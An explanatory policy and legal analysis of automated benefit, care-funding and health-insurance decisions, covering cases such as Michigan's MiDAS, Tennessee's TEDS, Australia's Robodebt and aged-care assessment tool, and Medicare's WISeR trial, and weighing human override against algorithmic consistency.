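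A review of 22,000 of these fraud findings concluded that 93 per cent involved no fraud. The 2019 summary attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, while Courthouse News describes it as a state review released in December and covering October 2013 to August 2015, but both give the same percentage. This figure is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, not the share of all claimants whom the system wrongly accused. The reviewed findings were right 7 per cent of the time, far below the 98 per cent certainty that an office needed in the earlier calculation before refusing someone automatically.

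Two lawsuits followed, and neither produced a sweeping judgment. In the federal case, *Cahoo*, an appeal court decided in 2019 that the claimants had adequately alleged a violation of due process. That decision let them continue but did not establish that they were right. By then this was their only remaining claim, according to FindLaw's copy of a 2023 opinion. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan also refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The claimants also complained that staff sometimes applied the logic trees as rigidly as the software did. An employee who had to follow the tree would not have protected anyone who failed to return the form.

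The state case, *Bauserman*, ended in a settlement. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled that the claimants could receive money for what they had gone through. The state then agreed to pay $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022), and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases. Bridge Michigan (2024) writes that the system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and that the state acknowledged that no human had double-checked its conclusions. But Carr (2024) explains in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the settlement covers only about 3,000 people, which works out to an average of under $7,000 each.

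### Idaho and Arkansas: formulas for care

The Idaho and Arkansas systems were used to calculate how much care a disabled person could have, not to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. They were much like the program in the earlier home-care assessor example.

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for support at home and in the community. From 2011 a new formula set these budgets, and many people had theirs cut. They sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state had told them the lower figure by letter without properly explaining it, and in 2015 a federal appeal court upheld an order that blocked such cuts until the state sent better notices.

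The more unusual ruling came in 2016, when a federal trial judge examined the formula itself. The state had built it from records of past participants, had thrown out many of them because they were incomplete or not believable, and had not shown that the rest gave reliable budgets. The judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily, which violates due process. Explaining the budgets more clearly in a letter would not have fixed this. He also found faults in the appeals, where officials lacked clear written standards and many participants could not argue their case without a suitable representative.

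Nurses in Arkansas used to recommend how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed, using their own judgement. In 2016 the state replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long assessment and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Nurses still visited and asked the questions, but they could no longer change the result. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and others whose hours fell sued in state court.

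The plaintiffs won because of how Arkansas had adopted the rule. State law requires an agency to give the public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment. The agency had announced a new care programme, but it did not tell people in the notice that an algorithm would now allocate the hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the method in 2017, and a county judge made the ban permanent in 2018. The case is close to Citron's concern about rules that enter through software. The victory was quite limited, because a state that follows the right procedure may adopt an equally harsh formula, and Arkansas did later introduce another assessment system.

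### Tennessee: a system that could not see who was eligible

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it introduced the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), built by the consulting firm Deloitte. TEDS applies fixed rules and can approve or refuse coverage without human intervention, often overnight. The state had a clear reason to automate, because before the pandemic TennCare processed about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 other eligibility checks a month.

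The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee issued the main judgment on TEDS, *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), after a five-day trial. The judgment gives the most detailed account of such a system. Someone can qualify for TennCare through any of dozens of categories, each with its own income rules. When TEDS started, it did not reliably load the data that identified some of these categories. Michael Hill, for example, qualified as a "disabled adult child", a category in which his Social Security income did not count. TEDS put him in a different category, counted too much of his income and found him ineligible. Its arithmetic was correct, but it used the wrong category, much as the Dutch recommendation relied on an old salary.

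Other failures involved misdirected mail. While moving old records into TEDS, TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number, and then sent her letters to the wrong address. When she did not answer them, TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. She missed an operation that TennCare had already approved.

Staff made mistakes as well. They could have found some of the missing data elsewhere in the system, but they did not always look. In 2023 one employee wrongly sent Patrick Guyton a letter saying that his coverage would end, because the information was not where the employee normally looked. TennCare's director argued that TEDS was designed to check every category, and blamed its wrong results on inaccurate data, workers' errors and other defects, but the court rejected this defence. If the system can't recognise a category, that category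 is closed to the people in it, even if the system was designed to check it. Because several of the closed categories were for disabled people, the court found a violation of the Americans with Disabilities Act.

The notices made these mistakes hard to discover. Every termination letter stated that TennCare had looked at the person "for different kinds of coverage", which the court found misleading. The letters cited a 95-page compendium of regulations instead of the rule that applied, and more than 179,000 people received this citation. An official admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but TennCare had put other software changes first for over three years. The letters also did not tell people that they could still send missing documents within 90 days and have their coverage backdated. The official said that TennCare did not want people to delay, but she gave no basis for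 expecting that they would.

TennCare also closed appeals that, in its view, did not raise a "valid factual dispute". Carlissa Caudill, who has severe lung disease, was eligible because she received Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for poor and disabled people. The questionnaire that was supposed to establish her eligibility did not include a question about this income. TennCare then closed her appeal because she had not identified its mistake, which she could hardly have done because the mistake was inside TEDS. The court held that this policy denied people hearings they were entitled to.

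The appeal figures can support arguments both for and against relying on later correction. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about terminations and renewals, and resolved 74,629 (about 84 per cent) in the person's favour without a hearing. The 84 per cent is not an error rate, because some people won by sending late documents and people who never appealed are not counted. Another 5,767 appeals ended without a hearing, a favourable result or a withdrawal. Backdating coverage also has limits. Caudill spent two months without coverage and avoided treatment she could not pay for. TennCare later backdated her coverage to fill the gap, which would have paid for the treatment if she had received it.

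The judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are entitled to. He did not accept every complaint. The plaintiffs failed to prove, for instance, that TennCare had no system at all for helping disabled people through the process. He left the decision on a remedy for later.

### Which part was unlawful

| Case | The reason given | The hearing | The rule or its data | How the state adopted the rule |
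|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, *Cahoo* | Inadequate notice, as alleged | No chance to object before penalties, as alleged | The remaining claim concerned procedure | Not the issue |
| Idaho, *K.W.* | Unlawful: letters did not explain the cuts | Unlawful: unclear standards and too little help | Unlawful: unreliable data made the budgets arbitrary | Not the issue |
| Arkansas, *Ledgerwood* | Not the ground of the ruling | Not the ground of the ruling | Not the ground of the ruling | Unlawful: the public notice did not disclose the method |
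| Tennessee, *A.M.C.* | Unlawful: misleading and unspecific letters | Unlawful: TennCare closed appeals that deserved a hearing | Unlawful under disability law: the system missed whole categories | Not the issue |

None of these courts held that every automatic refusal is unlawful, or that a person must make the first decision. The Tennessee plaintiffs did not ask for that. They wanted TennCare to consider every eligibility category, send individual notices and offer a real chance to appeal, which it could in principle do while TEDS continued to make the decisions. Similarly, Idaho could repair its formula, and Arkansas could publish one properly. The rulings also have limited authority, because a trial court's judgment does not bind other courts. Medicare's automated screening of medical claims raises separate questions, which are better treated with those about health insurers.

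The Supreme Court has accepted at least one large automatic cut. Before *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), Congress had reduced a deduction that increased many working families' food stamps, and Massachusetts applied the change to everyone through a mass computer update. The Court found no violation of due process, because Congress had changed the entitlement itself and nobody had a right to the old amount. An agency that automatically applies a plain rule to undisputed facts therefore runs a fairly low legal risk. The risk grows when its software has to infer something about a person, such as her honesty or her need for care.

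Due process also leaves it to the recipient to request a hearing. If she receives a clear notice and does not request one, the payment can stop without anyone having judged her case. Like Article 22, *Goldberg* gives her a right that she must invoke herself, though she can invoke it before the harm occurs. Courts would need a further rule, which none of these courts imposed, to make an official review the file of someone who does not respond.

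### Getting at the evidence

The winning plaintiffs in Idaho and Tennessee could show how the systems worked because the lawsuits forced the states to disclose them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines how often such access matters. It covers 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields from policing to credit, and records how much evidence about the system the affected people obtained. Full access meant the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant the outputs, or patterns in the results.

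People with some access succeeded in 101 of the 109 disputes that had ended (93 per cent), while those without access succeeded in one of 11. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Four people or groups received detailed explanations but had no means of checking them, and all four lost.

Stewart acknowledges that these numbers don't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. His coding adds to this problem because, in borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a sign of a good case. He coded everything alone. The counts differ slightly between his tables, and he describes a few lost cases as having had access in one place and none in another. He also defines success broadly, including settlements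 of at least $50,000 and Britain's withdrawal of an algorithm for school exam grades.

For benefits, the contrast rests on very few cases. Of the 30 benefits disputes on Stewart's list, all 20 finished ones with access count as successes, but only three finished without access. One of those three also succeeded, in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators reversed mass lockouts from unemployment accounts.

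The finding is still plausible because it fits the individual cases. A participant in Idaho could learn that a formula had produced her budget without learning that its data were bad. Stewart proposes letting refused people test the system themselves, without seeing the code, by changing their details and checking whether the result changes. Michael Hill's sister might have entered him as a disabled adult child and seen the refusal change to an approval. But she would have needed to know that the category existed, and Stewart accepts that many people would need professional help. A test would not have helped DiJuana Davis until she knew her coverage had ended, and she learned that only when she called TennCare three days later.

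## What happened in Australia when assessors could not change the computer's result?

After 2016, nurses in Arkansas still asked disabled people about their needs but could no longer change the hours of care that the algorithm set. On 1 November 2025, Australia introduced much the same arrangement nationwide for older people who need help at home. Two years earlier, a public inquiry into another automated system had told the government how to handle automated decisions.

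### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a method known as Robodebt to find people it had supposedly overpaid. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lost her job, and lived on benefits in the second half. Her benefits depended on her fortnightly income, and she truthfully reported that she had none. The software divided her yearly income by 26 and assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she was out of work. It then calculated a debt, which she had to disprove with old payslips. Staff used to investigate such discrepancies, but Robodebt removed most of that work.

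A yearly average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on such an average was unlawful, and it later promised to refund about 470,000 debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had criticised the scheme much earlier. According to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, he wrote that people need to know which facts an agency relied on and what they must address to challenge its decision. The first letters about the debts did not make this clear.

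A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. The first was to give people a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and to make the business rules and algorithms public. The second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. Neither recommendation would require that a person be able to change a result before it takes effect.

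### When the law says "may" and the software says "must"

Robodebt relied on a bad calculation, but automated decisions can be unlawful even when the calculations are right. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits. The penalties get heavier with repeated failures, ending in cancellation of the payment. A law passed in 2022 gave officials discretion over whether to cancel, but the software went on cancelling payments automatically.

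The Ombudsman investigated and published *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework: When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't* in August 2025. According to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*, he found that the cancellations under the relevant section were not lawful and that the two agencies involved had not updated their processes and computer systems to match the law. He counted 964 people who lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

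Lawyers call this mistake fettering a discretion. If a statute says that an official may cancel a payment, the official has to check whether the conditions for cancelling are met and then decide whether to cancel in this person's case. The software only checked the conditions. Australia's main statute on judicial review, from 1977, treats applying a rule or policy without regard to the merits of the particular case as an improper use of power. As in the British Oxygen case, an office may still have a policy, such as "We cancel after the third failure unless there is a good reason not to", provided that somebody looks for the good reason.

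The rule predates the software. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), the department had refused unemployment benefit to a school leaver in Tasmania because its manual said that school leavers did not qualify until the summer holidays were over. A High Court judge held that the department could not use this general instruction in place of the individual judgement that the statute required. The jobseekers' software later applied general rules in the same way, but faster than a clerk following the manual.

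Programmers could tell the software not to cancel if the person was in hospital, homeless or recently bereaved. This would help many people, but anyone with a good reason that the programmers hadn't thought of would still lose their payment. The software could lawfully find the people who meet the conditions for cancellation and send their cases to an official to decide. Officials might well have cancelled most of the 964 payments anyway, but that is not a legal defence, because nobody had chosen to cancel them.

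Returning the decision to people is not enough if they know too little about the case. The Ombudsman's second report, in December 2025, examined the private companies that supervise jobseekers and recommend penalties. ACOSS's *Employment services are failing and need radical overhaul* (2025), a statement by a national council of welfare organisations, says that over half of these recommendations were later overturned. The companies had also failed to record people's full circumstances, which led to wrongful suspensions and cancellations. Even an official with complete discretion will probably follow the recommendation if the file contains little information.

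### How the aged-care tool sets a person's funding

Support at Home, which began in November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with washing. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets the priority, which affects how long the person waits. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the tool's algorithm as rules-based, so it is not a learned model.

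Aged care funding has eight levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. If the algorithm places someone one level too low, they lose between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Being placed too low counts as a refusal here, even though the person receives a letter approving them for care.

The assessor cannot change the level or the priority, even if she thinks the result is clinically wrong. She still helps draw up the support plan and approves some services, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* explains, but only within the limits the result allows. She is in almost exactly the same position as the invented assessor in the first section, who spent two hours with a disabled man and then had to accept the program's figure.

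Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the Department of Health and Aged Care's early guidance promised assessors an override, but that the department removed it before the tool went live. Emails in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show officials settling "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, has said she feels "fury" about what it has become.

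Members of Parliament could easily have missed the change. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, says that the ban on overriding appears on page 37 of a user guide for assessors. The guide refers to rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which doesn't mention overriding. Senator Scarr, who sits on the committee that scrutinises such rules, said the committee had been given no indication that there would be a ban. The Ombudsman nevertheless concluded that the law gives assessors no power to replace the result. Scarr and the Ombudsman can both be right, because officials have only the powers that the law gives them, so assessors can't override the result unless the law allows it. The omission is somewhat like one in Arkansas, where the state announced a new care programme without mentioning the algorithm.

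The rule against fettering protects older people much less than it protected jobseekers, because the software removed a choice that the 2022 law had given officials, whereas aged care assessors never had one. A court could therefore uphold an aged care result that everyone involved thought was absurd.

There are also doubts about how well the algorithm predicts what people need. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they then receive, and check whether it produced good results for them. There is no public evidence that the department did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. The article also says that the tool combines 11 validated questionnaires whose errors compound. That claim may be too pessimistic, since errors in opposite directions can cancel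 out. But if the experts' estimates were too low for people with dementia, for example, everyone with dementia would get too little support, and careful interviewing would not correct it.

### The complaints, and what reviews changed

*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that on 9 February 2026 an independent member of Parliament asked the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "robo aged care". In March Rae said on the radio that the Integrated Assessment Tool was doing a good job. In April the Ombudsman announced an investigation, which the country's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

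By early June, 989 people had asked for a review of a decision made with the tool. In the whole of the financial year 2024–25, under the old system, 170 had done so. Per month, that is about ten times as many requests. The department had finalised 606 of them, and Liao gives the outcomes for 541:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
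| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not listed | 65 | 11% |

Critics can point out that the department changed 59 per cent (132 of 224) of the decisions it either affirmed or changed. Its defenders can answer that few people requested a review. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they continued at that rate, the 989 requests came from less than 1 per cent of the people assessed. As with the Tennessee appeals, neither figure is an error rate. The counts also don't show whether reviewers corrected an assessor's answers or disagreed with the formula, which matters for deciding what to fix.

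Motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses people and often kills them within a few years, exposed a fault in the formula fairly clearly. A man may still be able to walk and dress on the day of his assessment, and the assessor correctly records this, but six months later he can do neither. The tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of such cases, and on 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with this disease. That helped them, but not people with other illnesses that progress as quickly. The provider association Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of wrong outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The association has a financial interest in higher funding, though, and its examples cannot show how common such outcomes are.

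### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably, and said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". Orange City Life also quotes him as saying that the department had not understood the legal framework it was creating, and might still not understand it.

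The department had complied with neither of the Royal Commission's two recommendations. Its failure to explain the rules is more serious, because it could have published them at any time but could hardly have set up a national auditor by itself. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Without more transparency, he wrote, the tool was a "technological black box". Yet the tool is a set of fixed rules, which anyone could check if they could read them.

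UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, and had not enforced the quality checks in its contracts with the companies that employ them. It also made too little use of complaints to find faults. One family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months.

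Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how many people got a wrong one. So his report is strong evidence that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool, but weak evidence that the tool is usually wrong. He asked for an independent clinical evaluation, and the government has announced a review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

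One of his 10 recommendations was to change the law so that the officials who make assessment decisions could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

### Consistency and limited money

The best argument for the tool comes from the department, which argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. If assessors could change results, an older woman's funding might depend on whether her assessor was generous or strict, or on how well her daughter argued. The Ombudsman's finding about qualifications gives this argument some unintended support, since an override would give power to assessors whose training nobody had checked. But the algorithm also relies on those assessors, because it can use only the answers they enter.

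In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and the 200,000 assessments that informed later changes to the algorithm. Liao reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. These statements can both be true if the department tested the questions but not the rules that now convert the answers into funding. The Ombudsman took a similar view, because the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Trials in which assessors could still correct a bad result would also reveal little about the harm such results do when nobody can correct them.

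The cost of overrides is easier to estimate. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If assessors moved 10 per cent of them up one level, at A$5,300 to A$20,000 each, the extra cost would be about A$207 million to A$780 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of the A$44 billion aged-care budget. One member of Parliament said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous year. Rae blamed the underspending on providers that could not expand quickly enough. If he is right, some of the extra funding would buy no care, at least at first.

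Scarcity is a better reason to stop assessors from changing a person's priority than to stop them from changing a funding level. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, and if an assessor moves one of them forward, others wait longer. An assessor can't judge whether her client is worse off than people she hasn't met. This is a good reason to rank people by a common method and perhaps to limit the number of exceptions, but not a very good reason to ban exceptions entirely, because an algorithm that doesn't account for a fast-moving disease also ranks people badly.

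### The bill and the escalation route

The opposition, the Greens and an independent senator sponsored a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it on 2 July 2026 (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let a qualified assessor raise a result that underestimates someone's needs or priority, but not lower a result. Decision notices would have to explain how the department used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm's result was wrong could be reassessed.

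Labor, the governing party, voted against the bill and controls the House of Representatives, which would have to pass it. But *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised his own form of human oversight on the day of the vote. Under the escalation route that followed, an assessor can refer a complex case to the department if the result does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao writes that assessors can then change the system's inputs, but that the algorithm still determines the final funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan "a sensible approach" and asked for more detail about appeals. The Ombudsman doubted that it was enough. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027.

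A review that could only correct the answers would help if an assessor had ticked the wrong box, but not in the case of the man with motor neurone disease, whose answers were accurate. To get him the right level of support, someone would have to enter false answers or have the authority to override the formula.

On 26 November a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations. The committee asked the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians can override the algorithms during assessments, which means the July bill had still not become law. It also wanted a review of how much older people pay towards their own care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

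### Computer-generated budgets for disabled people

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, is preparing a similar change. Until now, officials called delegates have decided which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for each person. A 2024 law allows a different process, in which an assessor records the person's needs and a fixed method turns that record into a budget. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reported in August 2026 that the scheme was still moving towards such tools and that many people feared "robo-planning".

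In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported that the scheme's staff had been told in a briefing that delegates would not be able to amend the budget the computer produced. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals and has been able to change a plan itself, would only be able to send the person for a new assessment. The agency responded that people, not computers, would approve the plans.

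That answer may be true, but a delegate who must sign off on a budget may still be unable to do anything about it if she thinks it is A$30,000 too low. If she can only ask for another assessment, the limit on the tribunal becomes very important. A new assessment can correct a mistake about the person, but it can't correct a formula that gives too little to people who need someone with them at night. A second assessor will report the same needs, and the formula will produce the same budget.

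### What an assessor adds without the power to decide

An assessor who can't change the result is still useful because she may notice things an online form would miss, such as a bath full of boxes, or no food in the house of a man who says he cooks every day. The computer's result can only be as accurate as the answers it uses, so it makes sense to pay a trained person to collect them. In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments.

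But she can't give the man a hearing. Even if he convinces her that he needs someone with him at night, the result won't change unless one of the questions covers that need. After talking to a sympathetic professional for two hours, he may wrongly assume that she made the decision. If he gets too little, he may blame her, or decide that there is no point in appealing because an expert has already looked at his case.

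Locking the result can also tempt assessors to record inaccurate answers. An assessor who knows the tool well can often guess which answer would move someone up a level. If she thinks a woman needs level 5 but expects the tool to assign level 4, she could record that the woman "needs help" with washing when "needs supervision" would be more accurate. Nobody has measured how often this happens in Australia. Such answers would bring back the inconsistency that the tool was supposed to remove, since clients of scrupulous assessors would get less, and would corrupt the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm. With an open override, the assessor could enter the true answer, change the result and write down why, and the department could see that it had a problem with level 4.

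This evidence does not prove that assessors would make better decisions than the algorithm. They might raise the wrong people's results, or nearly everyone's. The independent review could test this by having experienced clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results, then comparing their assessments with the tool's. If the clinicians agreed with one another but not with the tool, that would be strong evidence for allowing overrides. If they disagreed with one another as much as with the tool, the department's case for consistency would be much stronger.

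## Who decides when a health insurer uses AI to refuse care?

The Australian assessors are not allowed to change the computer's result, but clinicians at American health insurers usually can, and the law often requires one of them to approve a refusal. The main disputes are therefore about whether these clinicians really judge the cases and whether their employers profit from refusing care.

Insurers often require prior authorization, which means that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment, or the insurer may not pay for it. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, calls this one of the primary tools for restraining costs and notes that it can delay or prevent necessary care. The insurer mainly checks medical necessity, which roughly means that the patient's condition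 calls for the treatment under accepted medical standards and the plan's coverage rules. A spinal injection may be necessary for a woman whose leg pain has lasted for months despite physiotherapy, but not for a man who strained his back last week. Patients can still get a refused treatment by paying for it themselves, but few can afford one such as an implanted nerve stimulator.

Software can affect a case at several points:

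| Step | How software can approve | How it can delay | How it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Exempt doctors with a good record | Ask for a missing number | Reject an incomplete request |
| Reading the medical records | Find the evidence that the rules require | Ask for more records | Overlook that evidence |
| Applying the coverage rules | Approve at once | Put the case in a clinician's queue | Propose a refusal or issue one |
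| Setting the length of care | Authorise a number of days | Require a new request for each extension | End payment on a predicted date |
| Checking the bill after treatment | Pay it | Hold it for review | Reject a test that doesn't match the diagnosis |

### Approvals, batches and predictions

The design that is easiest to defend works like the school-meals office, with clinicians judging every request that the software doesn't approve. Cohere Health, which reviews Medicare requests in Texas, says that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, quotes this claim and reports officials' estimate that only 62 per cent of requests in Texas got approval on the first try. Both statements can be true, because a company whose software never refuses anyone may still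 refuse many people if its clinicians are strict, or if they take the software's failure to approve as a sign that something is wrong.

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used a system called PxDx to flag claims for tests it did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. PxDx checked claims after treatment, so a refusal could leave the patient with the bill. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported this in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. The doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to an extract in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer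 Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This is a good reason to automate approvals, but it doesn't explain what the doctors contributed to the refusals. Some of the tests may have been unnecessary, so the figures don't show how many refusals were wrong. But Cigna refused these claims on medical grounds, and nobody can judge a patient's medical needs in 1.2 seconds. Although the doctors were a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, the refusals were automatic in substance.

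Consumer Action (2023) reports that the tests typically cost a few hundred dollars, and that former employees said Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than appeal. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with about six million earlier patients. naviHealth served UnitedHealth and Humana in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. The government pays these plans a largely fixed amount per member, so they make more money when a stay ends early.

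Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and others sued the company in Minnesota. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed such refusals, that those who did won about 90 per cent of the time, and that the company knew this. The newsletter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. If the target applied only to averages, a reviewer who gave one patient three extra days would have had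 to cut those days from other patients' stays.

UnitedHealth has said nH Predict helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims against the company, but it let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty of good faith. Humana faces a similar suit. Neither case has established that the tool caused wrong refusals.

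Official investigations support part of the criticism. According to Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* (2025), a Senate subcommittee argued in October 2024 that Medicare Advantage insurers were deliberately targeting expensive care after hospital stays and replacing medical judgement with a financial calculation. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found insurers eventually approved about 95 per cent of the refused nursing-home stays that patients appealed, and 97 per cent where naviHealth had processed the request. The difference is too small to show that naviHealth's refusals were worse than other companies', and neither figure covers patients who didn't appeal.

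### WISeR: contractors who earn money from refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, used to require prior authorization for very few treatments. On 1 January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, a six-year trial in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the history of traditional Medicare. The trial started with 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections into the spine, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In each state, one private technology company reviews the requests.

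The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, expects these companies to use AI and clinicians to check whether a patient's documents meet Medicare's existing coverage criteria. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, uses AI to find specific information in patients' charts, according to its slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the aim is to automate approval wherever possible and that a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

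Some requests fail without a medical judgement. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) lets a company dismiss a request whose number is missing or invalid, and nobody reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary. If a doctor skips prior authorization and sends the bill after the treatment, the company asks for the medical records, and Medicare refuses to pay if they don't arrive within 45 days. Innovaccer dismisses about 22 per cent of its cases. Many of these dismissals are harmless, because the treatment or the doctor was never subject to WISeR, but others force the doctor to start again.

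The companies' pay is the most controversial part of the programme. Suppose Medicare spends an average of $8,000 on a treatment in some area and refused 10 per cent of such claims before WISeR. Taking 10 per cent off the $8,000 leaves $7,200, and the company gets 25 per cent of that, or $1,800, for each refusal. It gets nothing if it approves the treatment, approves a second request within 120 days, or has its refusal reversed on appeal. The digital rights group EFF, which sued CMS for records of the programme, reports that a low quality score for accuracy and speed reduces payments by only 5 to 10 per cent (EFF, 2026).

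If this company has 100 borderline requests and approves them all, it earns nothing. If it refuses them all and later reverses 60, it keeps $72,000, or $64,800 after the largest deduction for quality. The deduction would also reduce its other payments, and CMS can remove a company that makes many mistakes. CMS also says that the company bears the cost of reviewing repeated requests. But the company still profits whenever a doctor gives up, even if the doctor was right. CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

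Appeals are a weaker safeguard than they seem. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. A patient who goes without treatment because she can't risk an $8,000 bill therefore can't appeal, though her doctor can resubmit the request and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.

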